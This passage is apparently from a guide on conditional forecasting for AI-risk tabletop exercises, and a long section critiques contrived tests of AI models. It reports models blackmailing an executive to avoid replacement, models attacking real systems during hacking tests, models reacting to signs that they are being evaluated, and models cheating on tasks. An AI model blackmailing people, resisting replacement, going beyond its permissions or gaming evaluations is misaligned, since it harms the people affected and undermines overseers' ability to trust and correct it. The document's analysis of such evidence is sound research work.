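Students who first gave their own response made somewhat better estimates, but these were still more than 20 times too high. Even students who had just given a different response thought that nearly half of other people would give the one on the page. Asking students what percentage of people would say something other than the second word barely helped. Their answers implied that 56% would say the second word, compared with 64% among students asked directly. The true figure was 14%.

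These results suggest that it would help only a little if an organiser asked officials what criminals would do with a stolen model before she mentioned hospitals. The researchers point to a more promising method from earlier studies, in which people explained why a different outcome might occur. They suggest that explaining makes people reason about causes, whereas the students in their own experiments mostly relied on how well two words went together. Before estimating P(B|A), the officials could write down ways that criminals might hold a stolen model for 18 months without closing a hospital, such as selling it, using it for bank fraud or getting caught.

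Word associations are very different from cyberattacks, as the researchers acknowledge, so the students' fivefold overestimate doesn't justify dividing the officials' 30% by five. But the experiments are a reason to check how the officials arrived at 30%. If the correct figure were 10%, the overall risk to hospitals would fall only from 1.6% to 1.2%, but a hospital that had bought equipment specifically for use after a theft would have expected three times the actual benefit.

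### When a conditional forecast misstates what a policy does

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a minister about what a policy would do. Suppose Parliament is considering a law that would require AI developers to have a licence. Forecasters estimate a 14% chance of a serious AI accident within two years if the law passes and an 8% chance if it does not, so the law appears to make accidents more likely.

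In this invented case, the law actually cuts the risk by a third. The forecasts differ because near misses at AI companies, such as an agent that nearly escapes, make both the law and an accident more likely. There is a 20% chance of a run of near misses in the coming months. These would alarm the public, so Parliament would probably pass the law. They would also come from weak safety practices, which make an accident more likely.

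| | Run of near misses (20%) | No such run (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 70% | 10% |
| Chance of an accident without the law | 30% | 6% |
| Chance of an accident with the law | 20% | 4% |

The law passes in 22% of futures (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1), and most of those futures are dangerous ones. The chance of an accident if it passes is

(0.14 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.04) / 0.22 = 14%

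If it does not pass, most futures are safe ones:

(0.06 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.06) / 0.78 = 8%

The minister wants to know what the risk would be if she passed the law in every case, with or without near misses. It would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4%, or 7.2%. If she blocked the law in every case, it would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 6%, or 10.8%. The law therefore lowers the risk by 3.6 percentage points, although a simple comparison of the two conditional forecasts suggests that it raises the risk by about six.

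Both pairs of figures are correct, but one applies to learning that an event has happened and the other to bringing it about. An insurer who hears that the law has passed should use the 14%, because the news is evidence that the industry is in trouble. The minister should use the 7.2% and the 10.8%.

The organiser can get closer to the minister's question by including the common cause in the condition. She would ask for the risk with and without the law, first assuming there has been a run of near misses and then assuming there has not. This works only if she has thought of every important common cause. Alternatively, she can ask forecasters to imagine that Parliament decides by tossing a coin, so that they can't infer anything about the state of the industry from the law's passing. They then have to judge the law's effect from what they know about licensing, and nobody can check their answer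 directly unless Parliament really decides at random.

### Estimates with many steps

A forecaster can also use the formula for long stories to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. She divides the route to it into steps, estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a well-known example. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand their own situation. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.

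| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
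| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and by May 2022 had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He reported that putting low and high values into the premises of the first estimate gave results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were salient. It varied this much even though he had studied the question at length, which is a warning to an organiser who plans to collect a single figure from tired officials at the end of a session.

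One objection is that multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes the risk look too small. The multiplication is exact if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, but people find it difficult to estimate probabilities that way. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step considered separately has an average chance of 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%.

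The forecaster's mistake was to estimate the second and third steps without assuming that the earlier ones had happened. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so she should raise her estimate for the second from 50% to 82%. If both happen, she should raise the third to 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives a 36.5% chance of all three steps. Carlsmith noted a related problem in his own work, where his tests with ranges of values missed some of the correlations between premises.

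His estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or in which a badly designed system causes the catastrophe without seeking power. If those routes had a separate 4% chance, the total would be about 9%. People who quote his 5% as the risk from AI in general are therefore misreading it.

A sceptic can object that the 5% is too high because each conditional figure is probably inflated. Every premise in the table would make sense if the previous ones were true, and Koriat and colleagues found that people overestimate the likelihood of outcomes that fit a condition. Small errors of this kind multiply, so if each of the five figures after the first were a quarter too high (80% instead of 64%, 40% instead of 32%), correcting them would reduce the total from 5.1% to 1.7%.

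How a forecaster divides a story into steps also affects the estimate. Forecasters are often reluctant to call a step 98% likely, so a longer list can produce a lower overall probability. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, even if the forecaster would have said 40% when asked about the whole story at once. Carlsmith reworded his argument as three premises and again got about 5%, but he doubted that this removed much bias because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

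*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides much the same argument differently. It has a separate claim that some systems will be aware that they are AI and will know whether they are in training or in use. It describes its claims as closely related to Carlsmith's premises but not identical, so a reader who wanted an overall probability from the paper's list would have to estimate each claim afresh instead of reusing his figures.

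*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking the structure of another person's model and putting in one's own probabilities. This is a useful check. An official might get 5% with Carlsmith's premises and 15% with a list of her own. She then knows that she has either made a mistake in one of them or counted routes in her own list that his leaves out. She can't learn from the comparison which total is right, but she can check for these two causes.

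### Looking for events that would change people's minds

An organiser could also use conditional forecasts to choose a premise. If an event has a reasonable chance of happening and would greatly change people's estimates of how likely a disaster is, it is worth watching for and perhaps worth an exercise. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such events for AI.

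1. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which meant a population below 5,000.
2. The interviewee named earlier events that would substantially change this estimate and that had at least a 10% chance of happening. For each event, they gave a new estimate of extinction on the assumption that it had happened.
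3. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.
4. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of extinction if it did and did not happen.
5. The researchers ranked the questions by how much the answer would be expected to change a forecaster's mind.

As with estimates before and after an exercise, a forecaster's estimates for the case where an event happens and the case where it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each case, must average to the estimate she started with. If an event with a 20% chance would raise her estimate of extinction from 1% to 3%, her estimate must fall to 0.5% if the event doesn't happen.

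The ranking combines the size of the change with the chance of the event, so an event that would raise a forecaster's estimate from 1% to 50% but has a one-in-a-million chance of happening would rank very low. The highest-ranked question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet with an ineffective response. On average, the superforecasters expected its answer to resolve about 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction. The figure was about 3.6% for the question of whether, by 2030, AI systems would do serious administrative harm in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of its people for over a year.

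The best of ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But people visit these websites to forecast events that interest them, and the websites do not select questions for what they imply about extinction, so the popular questions were easy to beat.

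The scores also depend on what eight people said they would think in future. They spent no more than a minute on some of the questions, which involved very small probabilities and events decades away. A superforecaster who says today that a disaster would raise her estimate from 1% to 3% might react quite differently if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether people change their views as they predicted.

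The links in a tree did not have to be causal, so preventing a highly ranked event would not necessarily reduce the risk of extinction. Administrative harm, for example, might be alarming mainly as a sign that governments are careless with AI. Preventing the harm without addressing the carelessness would then remove the sign but leave most of the danger. The institute treats forecasting which policies would reduce a risk as a separate stage.

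In April and May 2023, the institute ran another study, which used conditional questions to find out why people disagree about AI risk. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

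Both groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The question most likely to bring them together was whether METR would find that AI systems could act independently in several demanding ways, including avoiding deactivation outside a controlled environment. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement was therefore not about the next few years. When the groups considered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, their median estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

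The wording of that question shows how much a forecast can depend on how its condition is defined. An AI system might avoid deactivation by renting machines from several cloud companies, so that one copy survives when somebody shuts down another. Or it might have to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder. Two forecasters could agree completely about AI and still give different conditional forecasts because one pictured rented machines and the other a break-in.

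Anyone can now make forecasts of this kind on the forecasting website Metaculus. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on the site, includes the extinction question and four of the institute's most informative earlier events. Visitors can also forecast extinction assuming that each event does or does not happen.

### What happens to the score if the condition isn't met

If nobody steals the AI model, the officials' 30% can't be checked. The usual rule is to cancel the forecast, as a bookmaker returns the stakes when rain prevents a match. A forecaster who gives answers for both "if A" and "if not A" gets a score for whichever case occurs.

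A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster's real estimate of P(B|A) is q and she reports f. If the organiser cancels the forecast whenever A fails to happen, her expected score is

P(A) × [q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²]

The part in brackets is smallest when f equals q, whatever P(A) is, so she still does best by reporting what she believes. But she loses little by exaggerating when the theft is unlikely. If she believes 30% and reports 60% to get attention, the part in brackets rises from 0.21 to 0.30. If the theft has a 2% chance, this worsens her score by only 0.0018 on average. The organiser would also need to ask about 50 such questions, each with a different condition, to expect to be able to score one answer.

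She could ask for P(A) and P(A and B) instead, because she can score both at the deadline whatever happens. The officials would say 2% and 0.6%, which imply a 30% probability of B given A. But if there is no theft, the scores depend only on how low the figures were. An official who had said 2% and 1.8%, implying 90%, would score almost as well.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends another approach, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgements. An organiser can calculate these scores straight away, even for events that may never happen. But forecasters who share a mistake will predict each other very well. Every student in Koriat's first experiment overestimated, so a student who expected the others to do the same would have earned an excellent score. Reciprocal scoring is therefore better at reducing carelessness than at correcting inflated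 conditional predictions.

The ministry could test this more directly by giving the same officials conditional questions whose conditions are often met. It could ask, for example, whether a hospital will cancel operations if one of its software suppliers has an outage this quarter. After a year it would know whether its officials' conditional forecasts tend to be too high, though not whether the officials make the same error about rarer and stranger events.

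Researchers have also rescored old forecasts as if history had gone differently. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would become declared nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. Specialists did better than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057.

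The researchers then changed the outcomes. If they counted Iran as a nuclear power from 2008, the specialists' advantage grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If they added Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, it shrank to 0.36. The 1997 group had also estimated the chance of nuclear war, and there the change made a bigger difference:

| History used for scoring | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
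|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war, as happened | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

In either imagined nuclear war, the specialists lost their advantage. Tetlock and colleagues had rescored existing forecasts as if the war had happened, without asking anyone to forecast under that assumption. The specialists had put the chance of war within ten years at 5% on average, and the others at 13%. As the researchers point out, whoever gives an event the higher probability scores better in a history where it happens. The result therefore doesn't show who understood nuclear war better, or how well specialists forecast once one has begun.

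The same thing can happen informally in an exercise. Once the agent escapes in the scenario, an official who had put the chance of that at 10% can look wiser than a colleague who had put it at 1%. The escape isn't evidence for either estimate, because the organiser chose it. The organiser can remind the group of this before anyone gives a final estimate.

For forecasts of catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −ln(f) if the event happens, where f is the probability she gave it. If two forecasters gave a disaster chances of 1% and 0.1% and it happened, their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score therefore gives the second forecaster a stronger reason to check whether she really means 0.1%. Neither score can be applied to a conditional forecast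 whose condition is never met.

The conditions in the newest conditional forecasts about AI may be hard to check. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The audience at Harvard in March had assumed that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Suppose one leading company delays a model by four months for safety tests, and the superhuman researcher arrives in 2028. The forecasters could say that the forecast no longer applied because developers had slowed down, and a critic could reply that four months at one company did not count. Forecasters can prevent that argument by stating beforehand how long a delay counts as a slowdown, how many companies it must involve and who will decide. For the theft it assumes, the ministry could require the developer or the police to confirm that someone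 outside the company has copied the model.

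## Judging contrived tests of AI models

Suppose an engineer runs a red-team scenario 100 times, each time leaving a server password where an AI model can find it and announcing that the model will be shut down. In 60 runs, the model uses the password to copy itself. The ministry's officials, who read this result a week after their exercise, could conclude that the model can escape, that it does so in about 60% of runs of this test, or that it will often do so in customers' offices. The engineer has good evidence for the first two claims and almost none for the third.

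### What changes when a model takes the test

Officials at a tabletop exercise know that the escape is fictional and have agreed to suppose it happens. An engineer testing a model has no such agreement with it. She may not tell the model whether the situation is real, or she may tell it something false, and she has to interpret whatever the model writes about this, just as she interprets its other outputs. The model's actions can also have real effects if it has access to working computers, whereas an official's order to disconnect a data centre has no effect outside the exercise.

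The engineer can also run a test hundreds of times from exactly the same starting point, which an exercise organiser can't do because officials remember the first session when they play the second. She can measure the model's failure rate, change one sentence of the premise and measure it again, so she can easily add the control groups that AI tabletops have lacked. But she can just as easily rewrite the situation until the model fails. If she tries ten versions and reports the one with the highest failure rate, her 60% describes the worst version she found rather than a typical one.

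### Three claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can behave this way | A documented run, and a check that nobody told the model to do it and that it wasn't a simple error |
| It does so at some rate in this test | Many runs from the same starting point, fixed rules for counting, and a control version |
| It will do so at some rate in use | The behaviour of the model in a representative sample of real tasks, or an estimate of how often situations like the test arise |

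With 60 failures in 100 runs, the true rate in the engineer's test is probably between 50% and 70%. More runs would narrow that range but would not help her establish the third claim. The test estimates only how often the model acts harmfully in situations like the one tested, while the rate in use also depends on how common those situations are. If one in 10,000 customer tasks resembles the test, those tasks lead to six harmful acts per 100,000 customer tasks. If one in 10 million does, they lead to six per 100 million. These rates differ by a factor of 1,000 even though the test result is the same, and neither includes harmful acts in situations unlike the test.

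A low rate of harmful acts in use is not necessarily safe. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, the first rate means 600 harmful acts a day, and the second means about four a week.

### The blackmail experiment

The best-known test of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, studied whether models would turn against the organisation using them. Its main experiment worked as follows:

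1. The model plays Alex, an agent that reads all the email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. Its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests.
2. From the emails, it learns that the company is abandoning that goal and that an executive called Kyle will replace it that day with a model that has the opposite aims. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair.
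3. Other emails suggest that honest methods would fail. Colleagues have already tried to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the board are out of reach, and the people next in line for Kyle's job agree with him.
4. The researchers revised the wording repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They then ran the test 100 times on each of 16 models from several companies.

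The table shows how often some models blackmailed Kyle without being told to, both in the main experiment and in a version where the replacement had the same goals as Alex.

| Model | Conflicting goals and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |

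In a control version with neither a conflict nor a replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. Something about the conflict or the threat of replacement therefore caused the blackmail, since finding a secret wasn't enough. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero when the researchers removed just one feature of the story, the conflict, so neither figure is a good guide to what it would do in a real office with different emails.

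Anthropic then wrote a scenario to find out whether there is anything these models would never do. In this story, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the results cancelled it in more than half of their runs. The story's improbability hardly matters for this purpose, because one clear case is enough to disprove the claim that a model would never do something.

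### When the model said that the situation was real

In another version of the blackmail test, the instructions asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. In 500 runs, it said the situation was real 21.4% of the time and a test 64.8% of the time. In the rest, it did not commit to either. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test.

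Anthropic concluded that its tests might understate how often models would misbehave in more realistic situations. That is possible, but the 55.1% is not an estimate of what Opus 4 would do in a real situation, because nobody randomly assigned the runs to the two groups. Something else, such as how literally the model took the emails in a given run, could have made it both call the situation real and act drastically. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

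Raising the question of testing seems to have changed the behaviour a lot too, whatever the model went on to write about its situation. The percentages imply about 59 cases of blackmail in the 107 "real" runs and 21 in the 324 "test" runs. Even if all 69 undecided runs had ended in blackmail, the total would be 149 out of 500, or 30%, compared with at least 86% without the question. A perfectly realistic version of the test would improve the estimate of P(H|S), but it would not show how often an agent with a rival, a deadline and a compromising secret turns up in ordinary work. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the study.

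### The comparison with ape language

A month later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", many people took it as evidence that apes could form new phrases. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

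Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. Many studies relied on striking anecdotes, lacked control conditions or had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Some described models as "willing" or "pretending" when a simpler explanation would do. They said the story in the blackmail study ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model, so the study showed little about how often models would do such things in less contrived situations.

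They also compared many scheming studies, in which a model wavers between two conflicting goals, to a case where a model is told to recommend one dessert, reads that another is better, and wavers between them. They argued that the two results are formally the same, yet nobody would call the dessert case a threat to humanity. The comparison is a useful way to check whether a study is alarming because of its story rather than its evidence. But people want a model to treat blackmail differently from a choice of dessert, so a model that weighed both in the same way would have a serious fault.

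The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal doesn't fit the blackmail study well, because Anthropic ran each version 100 times on each model and included a control. The criticism of the story is stronger. A helpful comparison would keep the conflict and the threat but let the chief executive answer her email. Anthropic says that models generally preferred ethical methods when these were available, so blackmail would probably be much rarer in that version. If so, the 96% blackmail rate partly measures how thoroughly the researchers had closed off the alternatives.

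### Why researchers provoke rare failures

Anthropic replied to this sort of objection in the study. It said it had found the behaviour only by deliberately looking for it, and that it wanted to warn people before anyone was harmed.

Contrived tests can produce failures that are too rare to study by watching ordinary use. Suppose a model would misuse a password in one of every 100,000 ordinary tasks. A developer that watches 1,000 of these tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. It would need to watch about 300,000 for a 95% chance. If it watches 1,000 and sees nothing, it can rule out only rates above roughly 0.3%, which is 300 times the true rate. A contrived situation that provokes the failure in 60 of 100 runs gives the developer examples to study the same day.

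Researchers can also use a contrived test to compare remedies without knowing how common the tested situation is. When Anthropic added instructions that forbade using personal affairs as leverage, Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. This is good evidence that the instructions help in this test but are not enough.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that a single case can draw attention to a danger, but they want researchers to reproduce it before calling it a tendency. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and only more calls will show which. They also reject the idea that people should accept weaker evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. They are right about the evidence, since the size of a loss doesn't show that it will happen. But a larger loss justifies precautions at a lower probability, so a developer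 can sensibly guard against a failure it has seen only in contrived tests, though it shouldn't describe the failure as common.

### When the simulated internet was real

In 2026, models did real damage during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, describes four incidents in exercises where a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

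- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target, and deleted a user's account.
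- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine after trying to abandon the exercise, which another error prevented.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To find out whether the evidence justified this, Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received from the computers it was using, without the surrounding context. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the original model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps.

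Anthropic also edited the record and restarted the model from just before it committed to the attack. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model's output described it as real from about 11% to 88%. But the model took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of runs whether the signs were weaker or stronger. A plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet did stop the model from publishing the package by its original route.

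Opus 4.7's attack can't be explained by a false belief that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic asked it during the attack, it usually answered that the company was real, but also that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it touched the company's systems (69% before, 67% after), while a notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%. Such experiments can separate possible causes, although each began partway through a record that already contained misbehaviour.

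In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. Summerfield and colleagues had given much the same warning the year before.

UK AISI had its own incident in July, which it describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even when it answered, if asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Other companies' models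 produced similar results.

### What the incidents confirm

The incidents remove one reason for ignoring contrived tests. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose violence on stage does not predict how he behaves elsewhere. In 2026, however, models kept playing their test roles outside the test environment, and this affected real organisations. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. UK AISI's incident report, as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, made a similarly limited claim: "the behaviour was possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention".

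The incidents do not confirm the blackmail result in particular. The models were reckless in carrying out their assigned task of breaking into computers, but Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model was protecting itself, hiding its actions or pursuing any goal beyond the exercise.

They also don't give a rate for ordinary use, as the variation in the available figures shows. The second row uses the number of runs given in Anthropic's July report, and the third uses UK AISI figures that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

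| Runs examined | Harmful or unsanctioned behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 481 million Anthropic transcripts, mostly from tests and training | 7 runs | 1 in 69 million |
| 141,006 Anthropic evaluation runs with possible internet access | 6 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 122 attempts at two UK AISI exercises | 19 instances | 16 per 100 attempts |
| Simulated exercises designed to provoke Mythos 5 | 82% of runs | 82 in 100 |

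The rows cover different models and somewhat different acts, but most of the variation comes from the choice of situation. None of the four is a sample of customers' work, and someone could quote the last row to alarm the ministry or the first to reassure it.

Anthropic says the 82% is probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. The company doesn't know how often an impossible task or an unclear permission arises in real use. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did serious harm in 31% and 33% of runs of the same test. Comparing the models is more useful than any of the three percentages alone, though Anthropic has reservations about using these tests to rank models precisely.

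In all the harmful runs, the models had described at least part of the situation as fake, and this time they were right. In the blackmail experiment, by contrast, Opus 4 behaved better when it said it was being tested. A likely explanation is that a model which recognises a test of its honesty has a reason to be honest, while one which thinks a hacking exercise is simulated has a reason to think hacking is allowed. Testers therefore can't correct for artificiality by assuming that rates of harmful behaviour are always higher in real use than in tests, or always lower.

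Contrived tests can also miss a failure. Anthropic tests its models for bad behaviour before releasing them, but it had never given one a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Its earlier results were therefore evidence only about the situations its staff had thought of.

### Models that suspect a test

Tests are harder to interpret when models can tell they are being tested. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) reported research showing that Chinese models' awareness of being evaluated had risen within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. In November, Anthropic said that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent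 models did. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Suspicion matters most if it changes what a model does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this with a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

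| Anthropic model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Here the experimenter decided which runs contained the sentence, so comparing the runs shows what the sentence caused, which Opus 4's own statements in 2025 could not show. The result is still small, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative. peralice also chose the sentence because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. In addition, telling a model about a test is different from the model suspecting one.

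If the result holds up, a developer could easily misread an improvement. Fable 5.2 cheated far less than its predecessor even without the sentence, which might mean that it is more honest, that it recognises this sort of task unprompted, or both. It did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had a flawed scoring system but wasn't designed as a trap. A model that has learned to spot traps could cheat on almost none of them and still take shortcuts on ordinary tasks.

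If the rate in the engineer's password test fell from 60% to 5% in the next version of her model, she would need to check why. She could report how often the model mentioned being tested, and compare its behaviour with and without a sentence telling it that it was being tested. She could also repeat the test with details from real customers' tasks, while keeping the model away from any system it could harm. If the rate rises back towards 60% as the test becomes harder to recognise, the new version has mainly become better at recognising tests.

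## Ending the exercise and reporting the result

The exercise may still affect what the ministry's officials believe after they return to work. Before they leave, the organiser has to get them to stop assuming that an agent has escaped and check whether their estimates have changed. She also has to write a report for people who did not attend, some of whom will look in it for a forecast.

### A closing procedure

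The procedure has six steps, the first before the session and the last some weeks after it.

1. Before anyone sees the premise, each official privately estimates the probability of the escape. A question about the escape alone would give the premise away, so the organiser hides it in a list of eight events, such as a strike by hospital staff.
2. When play stops, the facilitator announces that the assumption is over. No agent has escaped, and nothing in the scenario is evidence that one will.
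3. Each official writes an account of how the 18 months pass without the escape, in as much detail as the story they have just played.
4. The officials compare the escape with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened.
5. Each official privately divides 1,000 versions of the next 18 months among a complete set of outcomes, so that the shares add up to 100%.
6. Six weeks later, the organiser asks for the estimates again without showing anyone their earlier answers.

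An account for the third step might read:

> At 19:40 on a Friday in March, an AI agent starts copying itself from a developer's test server to rented machines abroad. The engineer on call mistakes the traffic for a backup. At 20:05 the developer reaches its spending limit with the hosting company, which blocks the third machine and alerts the engineer's manager. By 21:00 the manager has disconnected the server and deleted both copies, and the ministry reads about the incident on Tuesday.

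For the fourth step, suppose developers have reported 12 smaller containment failures in the past 18 months, none lasting more than a day, and that one in 400 ordinary computer infections takes a week to contain. If the same fraction applies to agents, the expected number of week-long escapes is 12 × 1/400, or 0.03, which gives a probability of about 3%. An official who expects developers to run twice as many agents might double that estimate. One who thinks agents are harder to contain than ordinary infections can also raise it, but she has to explain why.

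In the fifth step, each version of the future goes on the line for the most serious thing that happens in it:

| Outcome over 18 months | One official's answer |
|---|---|
| An agent escapes, and containment takes a week or more | 40 |
| An agent escapes, and the developer contains it within a week | 160 |
| Agents try to escape, but none gets beyond its developer's control | 500 |
| No agent tries to escape | 300 |

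Nobody has tested the six steps together, and the evidence for each of them varies:

| Step | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Private estimates beforehand | Only sensible, since nobody can measure a change without them |
| Announcing the end | Only sensible, and probably not enough by itself |
| Explaining how the event fails to happen | Tested, mostly on students and sports fans |
| Base rates | Tested as part of a training course |
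| Outcomes that add up to 100% | Only sensible, though one successful course warned against exceeding 100% |
| A second estimate weeks later | Only sensible |

The evidence on base rates comes from the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped run. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the best forecasters tended to ask first how often that kind of event happens, and only then look at the details of the case. Training improved accuracy by around 10%, but the probability course taught several things at once, so we can't attribute the whole gain to base rates.

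### Explaining a different outcome

The third step has the most direct evidence. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports three experiments on whether explaining a second outcome undoes the effect of explaining the first. In one, 115 baseball followers spent 15 minutes reading about the seven teams in a division of the American major leagues. All except a control group then imagined that the Montreal Expos had won the division and wrote down evidence that might explain the win. Some then did the same for a second team. Finally, everyone estimated the probability that the Expos would win.

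| What participants explained | Average probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| The Expos | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then another team of their choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining an Expos win raised the average estimate by 23 percentage points. A second explanation, of another team's win, removed most or all of that rise if that team was a believable winner. Explaining a Marlins win made no significant difference. The Marlins were in their first season, and the control group expected them to finish last or close to it. People who struggle to explain an alternative may conclude that the first outcome was the likely one after all.

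A future in which every developer gives up AI agents next month would seem implausible to the ministry, like a win for the Marlins in the experiment. The spending limit and the alert are more useful because officials can believe in them. Officials should also write their own accounts, as the participants did, because the experiment did not test whether reading someone else's account works as well.

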